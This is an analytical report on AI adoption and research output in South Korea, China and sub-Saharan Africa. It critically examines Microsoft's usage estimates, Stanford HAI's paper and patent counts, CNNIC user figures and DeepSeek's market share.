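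Microsoft's evidence on policy comes from July to November 2025. In September the government turned its AI coordinating body into the National AI Strategy Committee, where several ministries make decisions together. Late in the year it announced more AI-focused science high schools outside the big cities and closer ties between leading universities and regional institutes. Microsoft also lists the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, among the steps taken in these months, but the National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

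Most of these measures came after AI use had risen from about 17% to 26%. They could have contributed to the faster growth of early 2026, but it is hard to see how, because a new committee gives few people a reason to use a chatbot and the planned schools have not opened. Policy is a weaker explanation here than in the United Arab Emirates, where the government's AI strategy came years before the growth.

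AI in public services would be a more direct route to adoption. Microsoft writes that South Korean schools, workplaces and public services now use generative AI, but it doesn't estimate how many people first used AI that way.

### Better Korean

As evidence on language, Microsoft cites AI models' scores on the College Scholastic Ability Test, South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original free version of ChatGPT, scored 16. GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft also reports that GPT-3.5 beat 70% to 80% of candidates on English-language admission exams but fewer than 5% on the Korean exam. GPT-5 was in the top 5% in both languages.

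The scores come from a leaderboard by the Korean company MarkerAI, which tests models on ten years of CSAT papers. The exam's Korean-language section mostly tests reading, so it is a reasonable test of whether a model can understand a difficult Korean text. It is a weaker test of whether the model writes natural Korean or knows about life in South Korea, which may matter more to someone writing to a landlord.

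The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is large enough to be clear even if the exact scores are somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o's score varies with the exam. Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Solves Korean CSAT in 35 Minutes and Achieves 'Top Grade'* reports 75 on one year's paper and 65 on the previous one. The same newspaper tested GPT-5 the day after its release, and its *Korean and English Grade 1, Mathematics Grade 2... GPT-5's 2025 CSAT Results* reports a score of 95 in Korean, not 100.

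GPT-5 may also have been trained on that paper's questions and answers, since students sat the exam in November 2024, nine months before OpenAI released the model. To guard against this, MarkerAI excludes models released after an exam from the official ranking for that exam, according to *What is the Korean SAT LLM Leaderboard?*

The dates are a bigger problem for Microsoft's account, which places the turning point in April 2025, when it says OpenAI released GPT-4o to all users. Models that handled Korean well were available months earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, with limited access for people who didn't pay, and Microsoft's own report of May 2026 dates the model to August 2024. GPT-4o's score of 75 was known by December 2024. By then another OpenAI model, o1-preview, had a nearly perfect score on the same paper, though only paying customers could use it.

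GPT-5 fits the timing better. OpenAI released it to free and paying users in August 2025, and adoption rose by 4.8 points in the second half of 2025 and by 6.4 in the first quarter of 2026. It may have been the first free model to handle demanding Korean reliably. But it was also better than earlier free models at mathematics, coding and much else, and any of these improvements could have attracted new users.

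### Ghibli-style pictures

In late March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, which let ChatGPT make much better images. People all over the world began turning their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. In South Korea the trend set a daily record for ChatGPT use, according to a Korea Times report of 1 April that Microsoft cites. Microsoft argues that the pictures brought in millions of first-time users because making one took no skill and the result was easy to share.

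This fashion is the only one of Microsoft's explanations that began early enough to account for growth in the first half of 2025, but it can't account for all of it. If 17% of people used AI in every month up to March, and the 25.9% for the half-year is a plain average of its six months, use in April to June would have to average about 35%, well above the 30.7% for the second half of the year. So AI use either was already growing before the fashion began or rose sharply in April and then fell.

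Many people probably made their pictures in the ChatGPT app on a phone. Microsoft doesn't measure phone use directly, so its figures could miss much of the craze.

The fashion also can't explain the later rise unless its users stayed. Microsoft writes that "engagement data suggests" many of them went on to try other features, but its report includes neither the data nor the number who stayed. A person who made one picture in April and never came back would count as a user in the first half of 2025 but not in the second, which would have lowered the later figure.

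### Japan and Thailand

If AI models' improvement in Korean raised AI use in South Korea, their improvement in Japanese and Thai should have done the same in Japan and Thailand. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist and a co-author of the paper on its method, takes this view in the *Special Edition* episode of Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president. He calls language the biggest factor in Japan, "similar to what we saw in South Korea", and says there is a very good correlation between how well models perform in a language and how many people use them, but he doesn't give its size.

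The models' Japanese improved. Microsoft reports that accuracy in Japanese on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o. The gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

Microsoft has no such scores for Thai, which isn't among the 14 languages covered by the test it relies on. The podcast instead describes five government lawyers who used AI to translate 70,000 Thai laws into English and compare them with OECD standards. They finished in three months. AI clearly works well enough in Thai for a demanding task, but this anecdote involves only five users.

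Both countries saw fast growth. The table compares them with South Korea and with places where language support should have mattered less or where AI use didn't rise as quickly. It uses Microsoft's figures up to the first quarter of 2026.

| Economy | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Gain, percentage points | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 | 43% |
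| Thailand | 9.1% | 12.4% | 3.3 | 36% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 5.8 | 34% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% | 2.4 | 21% |
| Taiwan | 26.4% | 31.8% | 5.4 | 20% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% | 5.8 | 16% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 2.7 | 18% |

Relative growth supports Microsoft's argument, since adoption in South Korea, Thailand and Japan grew about twice as fast as in the world as a whole, but the gains in percentage points don't. Japan gained 5.8 points, the same as the United Kingdom, where most people could use AI in their own language from the start. Thailand gained fewer points than the United States. Part of the apparent surge in Asia comes from low starting levels, which turn a modest gain into a large percentage increase. Of the three countries, only South Korea stands out on both measures.

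The language explanation does not fit Indonesia or El Salvador well. Average scores have risen across the 14 languages in Microsoft's test, which include Indonesian, but AI use in Indonesia grew only slightly faster than in the world as a whole. Spanish-speaking El Salvador is on Microsoft's list of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest, although models handled Spanish well early on.

The three countries continued to outpace the world in the second quarter of 2026. Japan rose to 24.7%, the largest relative gain of any economy, according to 凤凰网. Thailand was at 13.4%, according to RYT9.

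Even if AI use clearly rose in parallel in all three countries, that wouldn't show that language was the cause, because other possible causes were also present in more than one of them. OpenAI released GPT-5 everywhere at once, and the model improved in many skills as well as many languages. The image generator was also available worldwide. Microsoft credits new national policies in both Japan and South Korea. According to Hwang, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, it also credits digital infrastructure, consumers' openness to AI and a readiness to use new technology in daily life across Asia.

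Models now do about as well in both Japanese and Korean as they do in English, but South Korea gained almost twice as many points as Japan, so something other than language quality must explain the difference. A chatbot that works in the local language may be necessary but not sufficient for mass use.

Monthly figures would be a better test. If use in South Korea jumped in April 2025 and again in August, the image generator and GPT-5 would be the likely causes, while steady growth would count against both. In May 2026, Microsoft published a monthly graph for Japan, marked with the dates of OpenAI's releases, but did not publish one for South Korea. Comparing South Koreans who read English well with those who don't would help to isolate the effect of language.

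### Patents, models and users

South Korea was a strong AI producer before it became a heavy user. In 2024 it received more AI patents per inhabitant than any other country in the AI Index, while perhaps one in six of its working-age people used AI. In 2025 it produced five notable models, or about one per 10 million inhabitants, compared with 1.5 in the United States and 0.2 in China.

Private investment looks much weaker, at roughly $34 per person in 2025 compared with about $840 in the United States. Large companies such as Samsung, LG and Naver do much of the country's AI work, and the Index's measure leaves out what they spend on their own research. The figure therefore probably understates South Korea's effort more than America's.

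There is little sign that this domestic industry drove adoption. Microsoft's evidence on language and pictures concerns only OpenAI's products. Its telemetry also covers CLOVA X, the chatbot of the Korean internet company Naver, but Microsoft doesn't publish a breakdown by tool, so Korean models could have contributed without this showing in its reports. Of the places that produced notable models in 2025, only France and the United Kingdom now rank above South Korea in adoption, and each produced just one such model.

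## China and East Asia: first in papers, middling in use

Researchers in China publish more AI papers than those in any other country, and East Asia and the Pacific publishes more than any other region. But Microsoft puts AI use in China at 16.3% for the second half of 2025, which equals the world average and ranks 61st among 147 economies. Both the paper count and the adoption estimate have large gaps, because more than a third of the AI papers have no known country and Microsoft's list of tools omits Doubao, reportedly China's most popular chatbot.

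### How Stanford HAI counts papers

Stanford HAI identifies AI papers among OpenAlex's English-language computer science entries with the CSO Classifier, a program that uses a catalog of 15,000 computer science topics and 166,000 links between them. The program searches titles and abstracts for topic names, then for words with related meanings. It then drops poor matches and adds the broader topics that contain the remaining ones, so a paper on image recognition could also get the label "machine learning". This definition of AI is broad and covers 40.9% of OpenAlex's computer science publications for 2024.

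HAI then looks up the countries of the authors' institutions, which OpenAlex takes from the paper or infers from each author's recent publications. Each country gets one credit per paper, no matter how many of the authors work there. The table applies this rule and two alternatives to a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China.

| Method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
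| One credit per country (Stanford HAI) | 1 | 1 |
| One credit per author | 2 | 1 |
| One credit per paper, divided among its authors | 0.67 | 0.33 |

HAI's rule is simple, but it gives a country with one of a paper's ten authors as much credit as a country with the other nine. This favors countries whose researchers often work with colleagues abroad.

The shares in HAI's charts add up to 100%, so HAI must divide by the total number of credits, not the number of papers. If the paper in the example were the only one in the world, the United States and China would each have a 50% share, although each contributed to 100% of papers. China's 17.76% for 2024 is therefore a share of credits. The share of papers with at least one author in China is somewhat higher.

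The restriction to English probably lowers China's count more than any other country's. A separate count by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, also omits research published only in languages other than English, and its sources lack many Chinese journals, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes the data. An earlier CSET dataset, republished in Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), includes papers in Chinese but ends in 2023. Neither count for 2024 shows how much Chinese-language research would add.

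Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, warns that the restriction to computer science may exclude AI research in fields such as the social sciences. It is unclear which countries lose most from this.

### Papers with no known country

East Asia and the Pacific had 26.42% of the credits in 2024, but 37.33% went to "unknown". The table shows the published shares from the last two editions and the shares with the unknowns removed.

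| Region | 2023, published | 2024, published | 2023, without unknowns | 2024, without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and the Pacific | 34.46% | 26.42% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 18.15% | 13.52% | 22.5% | 21.6% |
| South Asia | 9.98% | 8.25% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| North America | 10.31% | 8.18% | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.18% | 4.27% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
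| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.66% | 1.21% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.89% | 0.83% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Unknown | 19.37% | 37.33% | – | – |

Among AI papers with a known country, the share from East Asia and the Pacific barely changed in a year. The region's published share fell by eight percentage points, but the published shares of all seven regions fell at once because the "unknown" category nearly doubled. Since the number of AI papers worldwide grew by about 6%, estimating the region's output from its published share would give a misleading drop of nearly a fifth.

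China's own share shows the same effect. It fell from 23.20% to 17.76% in the published figures but was 29.2% in both years without the unknowns. The published American share fell from 9.20% in the previous edition to 7.29%, a drop of 1.9 percentage points, although Stanford HAI reports a decline of 3 points. Without the unknowns, the American share rose from 11.6% to 12.0%.

HAI attributes the jump in unknowns to changes in the catalog's records, and its sector figures also suggest that the data changed. Academia's share of Chinese AI papers fell from 84.5% for 2023 in the previous edition to 54.7% for 2024 in the new one, while industry's share rose from 8.0% to 18.0%. Chinese universities can hardly have lost so much of the country's research in a year. American academia's share fell similarly, from 75.6% to 50.9%.

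Leaving out the papers of unknown origin assumes that they are spread across regions in the same way as the others, which may be wrong. If 30% of them came from East Asia and the Pacific, the region's share of all credits would be 37.6%. If half did, it would be 45.1%. The region's lead is more certain than its exact share, because Europe and Central Asia would overtake it only if their share of the unknown papers were about 35 percentage points higher than East Asia's.

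The unknown share is 37.33% in HAI's chart of regions but 39.25% in its chart of countries. HAI doesn't explain the difference, but it could come from how the charts group countries. A paper from Japan and Saudi Arabia might count twice in the regional chart but only once in the country chart, under "Rest of the world". The extra counts would make the unknown share smaller in the regional chart.

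### Volume and influence

China leads the United States in the number of papers and patents, but not in every measure of their influence.

| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations of AI patents | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |

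A country's paper count measures how much research it does, not how good the research is, and it depends on the country's population. China has about 17% of the world's people and 29% of the AI papers whose country is known, or 1.7 times its population share. The United States has about 4% of the people and 12% of the papers, nearly three times its share.

#### Citations

China's share of citations is larger than its published share of papers, which makes Chinese papers look more influential than average. This is another effect of papers with no known country. In the previous edition, those papers received 20.65% of the credits for 2023 but only 7.54% of the citations, so removing them changes the two shares by different amounts.

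After their removal, China had 29.2% of 2023 papers and 24.4% of the citations, while the United States had 11.6% and 14.1%. The average American paper therefore received about 45% more citations than the average Chinese one. HAI doesn't give the unknown share of citations for 2024, but it would have to be about 30% for China's share of citations to match its share of papers.

#### The 100 most-cited papers

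The list of the 100 most-cited papers is a better guide to major advances, and China has nearly caught up with the United States on it. China's count rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the American count fell from 64 to 46. HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024, up from 7 in 2023. Some of these papers also have authors in mainland China, so the combined total is between 41 and 56. If more than five of the 15 have no mainland author, China and Hong Kong together are ahead of the United States.

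The list includes about one in every 2,600 AI papers, so a few papers can noticeably change a country's position. Positions can also change as citations accumulate, and papers from 2024 have had little time to be cited.

Companies contributed six of the 100 papers for 2024, down from 19 for 2022, although they produce more than 90% of notable models. According to the previous edition, many industrial labs now publish less or disclose fewer details, so some of the most important American work may never appear in the list.

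#### Patents

China's largest lead is in patents, where its share is 74.2%, but this lead is also the hardest to interpret because standards for granting patents differ between countries. Ten years ago, China's share was below 20% and the United States was at its peak of 42.8%. Stanford HAI's text gives 15,290 American patents for 2024, but this should be 15,920, the figure in its chart, which fits the American share of 12.1%.

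Comparing China's share of patents with its 29.8% share of patent citations exaggerates the difference in quality. The patent share covers a single year, while the citation share covers patents from 15 years. Most of China's patents are recent and have had less time to attract citations.

Comparing patents of the same age avoids this problem, but about 44% of Chinese AI patents still have no citations ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. Citation habits may explain part of the gap. Inventors in every country mostly cite patents from home, and US applicants must disclose earlier inventions they know to be relevant, which tends to produce long lists of citations. HAI also finds that American filings often cite Chinese patents, much more than Chinese filings cite American ones, which is some evidence that Chinese inventions matter abroad.

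*China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), an article on the Index by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, opens with China's first place in papers, citations, patents and installed industrial robots. Its summary is fair on research, because it also reports that the United States produces more top-tier models and higher-impact patents. It mentions record adoption of AI but gives no adoption rate for China.

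### Microsoft's estimate for China

AI use varies more within East Asia and the Pacific than in almost any other region. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025 range from 60.9% in Singapore to 5.1% in Cambodia. Australia, South Korea and Taiwan are near or above 30%. China ranks below Vietnam (23.5%), Malaysia (19.7%), Japan (19.1%) and the Philippines (18.3%), but above Indonesia (12.7%) and Thailand (10.7%).

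The Philippines has less than a third of China's GDP per capita but a higher rate of AI use. The use of English in the Philippines may help explain the difference, but the Chinese figure is also one of the least reliable in the table.

Misra and colleagues give two figures for China, 15.4% in their table and 20% in their text. In the text, they also estimate that China has more than 195 million users and call it the world's largest AI market. The 20% is the average for the latest three months, which had risen from 8% since DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025. The table's average covers a longer period, including months before most of that growth. The American figures differ much less (26.3% in the table and around 25% in the text) because use there was steady.

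Averaging explains the difference within the paper, but not the 16.3% that Microsoft later reported for the second half of 2025. If 20% of working-age people in China were using AI by mid-2025 and the growth was sustained, as Misra and colleagues' findings suggested, the later rate should have been at least 20%. Either many people stopped using AI tools, or Microsoft calculated the two figures differently.

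Doubao's absence from Microsoft's list adds to the doubt. The list also lacks Kimi, the chatbot of the Beijing company Moonshot. According to a survey cited by China Daily (2025), more than 90% of Chinese users choose domestic models first, so the omission of domestic tools matters more in China than in countries where most people use ChatGPT.

Virtual private networks (VPNs) may make some Chinese users appear to be in other countries. Stanford HAI used to locate programmers by network address, but frequent VPN use in China and Hong Kong gave many of them the wrong location, so it now uses the locations in their profiles. Microsoft hasn't said whether it makes a similar correction.

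### Official user counts

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that publishes statistics on internet use, reports far more AI users than Microsoft does. Its count for June 2025 comes from Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, the December count from Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), and the latest count from Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

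| Date | CNNIC users | CNNIC, share of population | Microsoft, share of people aged 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% | About 8% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 15.4% in the table, 20% in the text |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 16.3% |
| June 2026 | More than 700 million | More than 50% | – |

Both sources show that AI use in China more than doubled in early 2025. This is good evidence that the surge was real, because one source is a state agency and the other is an American company's telemetry. But CNNIC's count of users was about 2.6 times Microsoft's in mid-2025 (515 million versus 195 million). By the end of the year it was nearly four times Microsoft's figure of 16.3% of the working-age population, or about 160 million people.

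The gap between the CNNIC and Microsoft figures is wider than it looks, because CNNIC divides by the whole population while Microsoft divides by people aged 15 to 64. If 85% of CNNIC's 602 million users were in that age group, about 52% of working-age people in China would be using AI.

The official counts also have weaknesses. The news reports don't specify how recently or how often someone must use AI to count as a user. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) describes the 700 million as an estimate. That estimate comes from a CNNIC report on generative AI, while the December 2025 figure comes from one on the internet in general, so the two may not be fully comparable. The Chinese government also promotes AI and benefits from evidence of rapid adoption.

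The reported uses suggest that CNNIC's definition is broad. According to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), 76% of users ask AI questions, 48% process images or videos and 38% process text. Many people could edit pictures or videos with AI features in ordinary apps without visiting a site on Microsoft's list.

China's official rate of 42.8% would place sixth in Microsoft's ranking, but the two aren't directly comparable, because surveys elsewhere also find more users than Microsoft does. In the United States, the survey result of 53% is nearly 1.9 times Microsoft's estimate. Dividing China's official rate by the same ratio gives about 23%, which would rank roughly 39th. Dividing the 52% for working-age people gives about 28%, which would rank roughly 25th. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that China's true position is well above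 61st and probably still below the leading countries of Western Europe.

The official figures also suggest that growth continued in 2026, with about 100 million new users in six months. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) does not list China among the Asian countries with the greatest movement in the first quarter.

### DeepSeek outside China

DeepSeek's chatbot is free on the web and on phones. The company also released its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

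Microsoft doesn't define market share. If it means the percentage of AI users who use DeepSeek, multiplying it by the AI User Share gives the percentage of working-age people who use DeepSeek.

| Country | DeepSeek's market share | AI User Share, second half of 2025 | DeepSeek users, share of working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
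| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

Outside China, DeepSeek has a large share of small markets. Its 89% share in China is almost certainly too high, because the count excludes Doubao.

The African figures need even more care. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* singles out Ethiopia and Uganda, but the 6.8% AI User Share given for both is only an East African average. Even with a 20% market share, DeepSeek would reach only about 1.4% of working-age people there. If Microsoft's "two to four times" refers to market share, the difference in users per person is smaller, because a lower proportion of people in Africa use AI.

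Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread to its free service, its open weights, restrictions on American services, and promotion by Chinese companies. The restrictions best explain its use in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where people have limited access to American chatbots. Price is a weaker explanation, since ChatGPT also has a free version, but it may still matter to people who reach that version's limits and have no credit card to pay for more.

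ChatGPT is available in most African countries, so promotion probably matters more there. Microsoft reports that DeepSeek and partners such as the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei marketed the chatbot in Africa and built it into telecom services, but gives no estimate of how many users this brought in. Local alternatives also affect adoption. DeepSeek has few users in South Korea and Israel, where Microsoft says established services already meet people's needs.

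Microsoft describes DeepSeek's growth as part of a race between the United States and China to spread their national models, and says open models can extend Chinese influence. Microsoft is a competitor in that race, with its own chatbot and a large investment in OpenAI. Its market-share figures for DeepSeek also miss one of the two ways the model spreads. Because the weights are public, a company in Kenya or Brazil can run the model on its own servers and offer it under another name. Microsoft's data would not count that company's customers as DeepSeek users, and the customers might not know they are using a Chinese model.

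## Sub-Saharan Africa: 0.83% of AI papers

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 16% of the world's people but accounted for 0.83% of AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's count. That is roughly 2,100 of the year's 258,000 papers. The true number of papers with an author in the region is slightly higher, because the percentage is a share of country credits. Excluding papers with no known region raises the share to about 1.3%.

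The region excludes Egypt, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, which the World Bank groups with the Middle East. Stanford HAI publishes no figure for Africa as a whole.

### One year, not twelve

Some African news sites mistakenly reported the 0.83% as a total for more than a decade. Sakwa (2026), in *Glaring Expertise Gap*, an article on the Kenyan technology site Techweez, applied it to all AI publications between 2013 and 2024. iAfrica, an African technology site, made the same mistake with both the 0.83% and the 4.27% for the Middle East and North Africa.

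The error is easy to make because the title of Stanford HAI's chart gives the years 2013 to 2024, while the percentages printed at the right-hand end of each region's line are for 2024 alone. Sakwa reads another line on the same chart correctly, giving East Asia and the Pacific 26.42% in 2024, down from a high of 35% in 2022.

The misreading would put the region's count at about 17,000 papers, or 0.83% of the roughly 2 million AI papers the world produced over the twelve years. That is eight times the number for 2024. The misreading also hides any change over time, which matters to governments that want to know whether their research is catching up.

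The evidence on how the region's share has changed is thin, because HAI prints no regional values for earlier years. The published share fell from 0.89% in 2023 to 0.83%, but only because more papers had no known origin. Among papers with a known origin, the region's share rose from 1.1% to 1.3%, the largest relative gain of any region.

That gain may not be real. The number of papers credited to the region hardly changed, at about 2,200 in 2023 and 2,100 in 2024. Either African researchers wrote many more papers and some weren't credited to the region, or their output was flat and the catalog was missing affiliations for a smaller share of their papers than of papers from elsewhere.

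### Papers per person

East Asia and the Pacific has about 32 times as many AI papers as sub-Saharan Africa, but it has nearly twice as many people. The table divides each region's papers by its approximate 2024 population, from World Bank figures. It leaves out papers of unknown origin, so all the rates are too low.

| Region | Population, millions | AI papers, 2024 | Papers per million people |
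|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 381 | 21,100 | 55 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 930 | 34,900 | 37 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 2,380 | 68,100 | 29 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 510 | 11,000 | 22 |
| South Asia | 1,960 | 21,300 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 660 | 3,100 | 4.7 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,290 | 2,100 | 1.7 |

East Asia and the Pacific publishes about 32 times as many AI papers as sub-Saharan Africa, but it also has more people. Per person, it publishes about 17 times as many, and North America publishes about 33 times as many.

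Sub-Saharan Africa's share of AI papers looks much less unusual when compared with its share of the world economy. The region produces just under 2% of world GDP and 1.3% of the AI papers whose region is known. Latin America produces more than 6% of world GDP but only 1.9% of those papers, so it publishes far less AI research relative to its GDP than sub-Saharan Africa does.

### How much is measurement

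HAI counts only papers in English. French is an official or working language in about 20 countries of the region, and Portuguese in Angola, Mozambique and a few smaller ones. If these countries account for a quarter of the region's counted papers and the English filter excludes an equal number of their papers, counting them would raise the regional total by 25%, to about 2,700. The real effect is probably smaller, since researchers in French-speaking countries often publish computer science in English, and the countries that produce the most research overall, led by South Africa and Nigeria, work mainly in English.

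Missing affiliations could matter more. Stanford HAI lists several reasons why a paper ends up with no country, including omitted or unstandardized institution names and authors with few earlier publications. First-time authors have no earlier work from which to infer an institution. A young research community has many such authors, and small universities are more likely to appear under inconsistent names, so African papers could be overrepresented among those with no country.

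Even so, the unknown papers can't close the gap. If 5% of them came from sub-Saharan Africa, nearly four times its share of the known papers, the region would have 2.7% of all credits. To match its share of the world's population, it would need about 40% of the unknown papers.

Catalogs may also entirely miss local journals, such as a university journal in Ghana or Tanzania, that don't register their articles with the international services catalogs draw from. The number of missing papers is hard to estimate because catalogs have no record of them.

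However, the 0.83% probably overstates the region's share of the actual work. HAI gives each country on a paper one full credit, which favors places that depend on foreign research partners, as small scientific communities often do. It also credits every country with which an author is affiliated, so a professor with posts in Cape Town and London earns a credit for both South Africa and the United Kingdom.

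Work on African problems by African researchers may also be counted under another country. AfriBERTa, a language model from 2021, covers 11 African languages, but its authors were at the University of Waterloo in Canada. AfroXLMR, another model for African languages, came mainly from Saarland University in Germany. Affiliation is a reasonable measure of where research takes place, but not of how much Africans contribute to AI.

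Together, these errors might double the region's share or reduce it somewhat, but a per-person gap of 17 to 1 is far too wide for them to explain.

HAI's chart doesn't break the region's papers down by country, and a regional average can hide large differences. South Africa has about 5% of the region's people but several of the region's best-funded universities. If South Africa produced a third of the region's papers, it would have about 11 per million people, the same rate as South Asia, and the rest of the region would have 1.2 per million.

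### Money and computers

Governments, universities and companies in sub-Saharan Africa spend roughly half a percent of GDP or less on research and development, compared with about 2% worldwide and the African Union's target of 1%. Because GDP per capita is also low, at around $1,500, this comes to less than $8 per person a year. The world average is about $270, some 35 times as much.

The gap in AI papers per person between the region and the world is smaller, at about 12 to 1, so African researchers seem to produce more AI papers per dollar of research spending than researchers elsewhere. The comparison is crude because spending data for many African countries are old or missing, and because most research money worldwide goes to industrial development, which yields few papers.

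Computing power is also scarce. Stanford HAI's policy chapter counts the large AI supercomputers that governments own or back, using Epoch AI's data. The per-person rates in the table are those counts divided by population.

| Region | Public or public-private AI supercomputers, 2025 | Per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85 | 6.0 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 | 4.7 |
| North America | 41 | 10.8 |
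| East Asia and the Pacific without China | 27 | 2.8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | 1.2 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 | 0.6 |
| South Asia | 2 | 0.1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | No entry | – |

The order of the last three figures in the chapter's highlights seems to give Latin America 3 machines and the Middle East and North Africa 8, but the chart and main text reverse these two numbers.

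HAI doesn't comment on the missing line for sub-Saharan Africa. Most likely, Epoch AI found no publicly backed cluster there large enough to include. The region does have some public computing, such as South Africa's national Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town, but HAI cautions that the data cover only machines suited to training advanced models. Each machine also counts equally, so a modest cluster in Chile adds as much to the total as one of Europe's largest.

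Europe's total rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely through a European program in which countries share the cost. Few African governments could afford such machines alone, so a shared program is a more plausible model for them than the national programs of the United States or China.

Researchers without a local supercomputer can rent time from commercial cloud providers, and HAI notes that many public users use private clusters this way. But providers usually charge in dollars, and their prices are no lower in poorer countries. A $2,000 training run is a small expense for an American laboratory but more than the average annual income in most of sub-Saharan Africa.

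Data rules make local computing more important. By 2024, countries in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures that require certain data to stay within national borders or restrict transfers abroad, according to Stanford HAI. Only East Asia and the Pacific had more, with 77. A hospital that may not send patient records abroad needs computers in its own country to train a model on them. Where local computing is scarce, such rules can block projects that could otherwise have used computers abroad.

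Electricity is a more basic constraint. About 600 million people in the region have no access to it, and many who are connected face frequent cuts. Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund paper's estimate that AI could make the region's economy about 4% larger over the next decade if electricity supply, internet access and digital skills improve. Without those improvements, the gain could be negligible.

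### Researchers who leave and conferences they can't reach

Emigration probably lowers the region's output, but the Index can't show by how much. Zeki's data on AI authors and inventors leave out the region, so a Nigerian doctoral student who moves to Toronto isn't counted as a loss for Nigeria. The African-language models from Canadian and German universities might have been developed in Africa, although the researchers might not have found the same supervision and equipment there.

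Visas are another barrier. Many of the most influential AI papers first appear at conferences in North America, Europe and East Asia, where researchers also find collaborators and employers. Canada refused visas to dozens of researchers, many of them African, who planned to attend the NeurIPS conference in 2018 and 2019. NeurIPS is the largest of the AI conferences that HAI tracks, with more than 26,000 attendees in 2025.

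Researchers who are refused a visa can still publish their papers, so visa rules can explain little of the gap in the number of papers. Visa rules may matter more for who gets noticed, cited and hired. HAI's attendance figures don't show where participants come from, so they can't be used to tell whether African attendance has grown. Researchers can now take part online without a visa, but they miss most of the informal meetings.

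Organizers have tried holding a conference in Africa instead. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) was planned for Addis Ababa in 2020 but moved online because of the pandemic. In 2023 it met in Kigali, Rwanda, becoming the first of the leading machine learning conferences to take place in Africa. A single meeting helps the people who attend that year, but the usual barriers return when the next one is held elsewhere.

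### What African researchers and governments are doing

African researchers founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly machine learning school and conference, in 2017. About 300 people came to the first one, in Johannesburg, and later meetings have moved around the continent, with smaller events in individual countries. The Indaba addresses two of the causes above, since participants can learn from leading researchers without emigrating and can usually travel there more easily than to Vancouver or Vienna. No study has separated its effect on the number of African papers from the effects of growing universities and cheaper tools.

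Masakhane is a volunteer network of researchers who work on African languages. In 2020, its members pooled their knowledge to publish machine translation benchmarks for more than 30 of these languages. Many contributors had no formal training in the field. The network later built datasets for other tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in a text.

This work matters well beyond research because companies can hardly improve a model in a language that has no test. Of the 14 languages in the test that Microsoft relies on, only Swahili and Yoruba are spoken mainly in Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa has around 2,000 languages, and Hausa, Amharic and Zulu each have tens of millions of speakers.

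Sakwa suggests that limited foundational research could explain why the continent has produced few eye-catching language models. The Index's regional chart of AI models shows 1,618 for the United States and has no line for sub-Saharan Africa, but Stanford HAI explains that the underlying data leave out the region's smaller, language-specific models. It names six missing models for African languages, including AfriBERTa, AfroLM and EthioLLM.

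These models are tiny compared with ChatGPT. AfriBERTa was trained on less than one gigabyte of text and still matched or beat larger multilingual models on several African languages. The World Bank recommends a similar approach in its October article on readiness, arguing that developing economies can gain most from affordable, task-specific "small AI" adapted to local languages and needs, rather than from building frontier models. By that standard, the number of leading models or supercomputers a country has is a poor measure of its success with AI.

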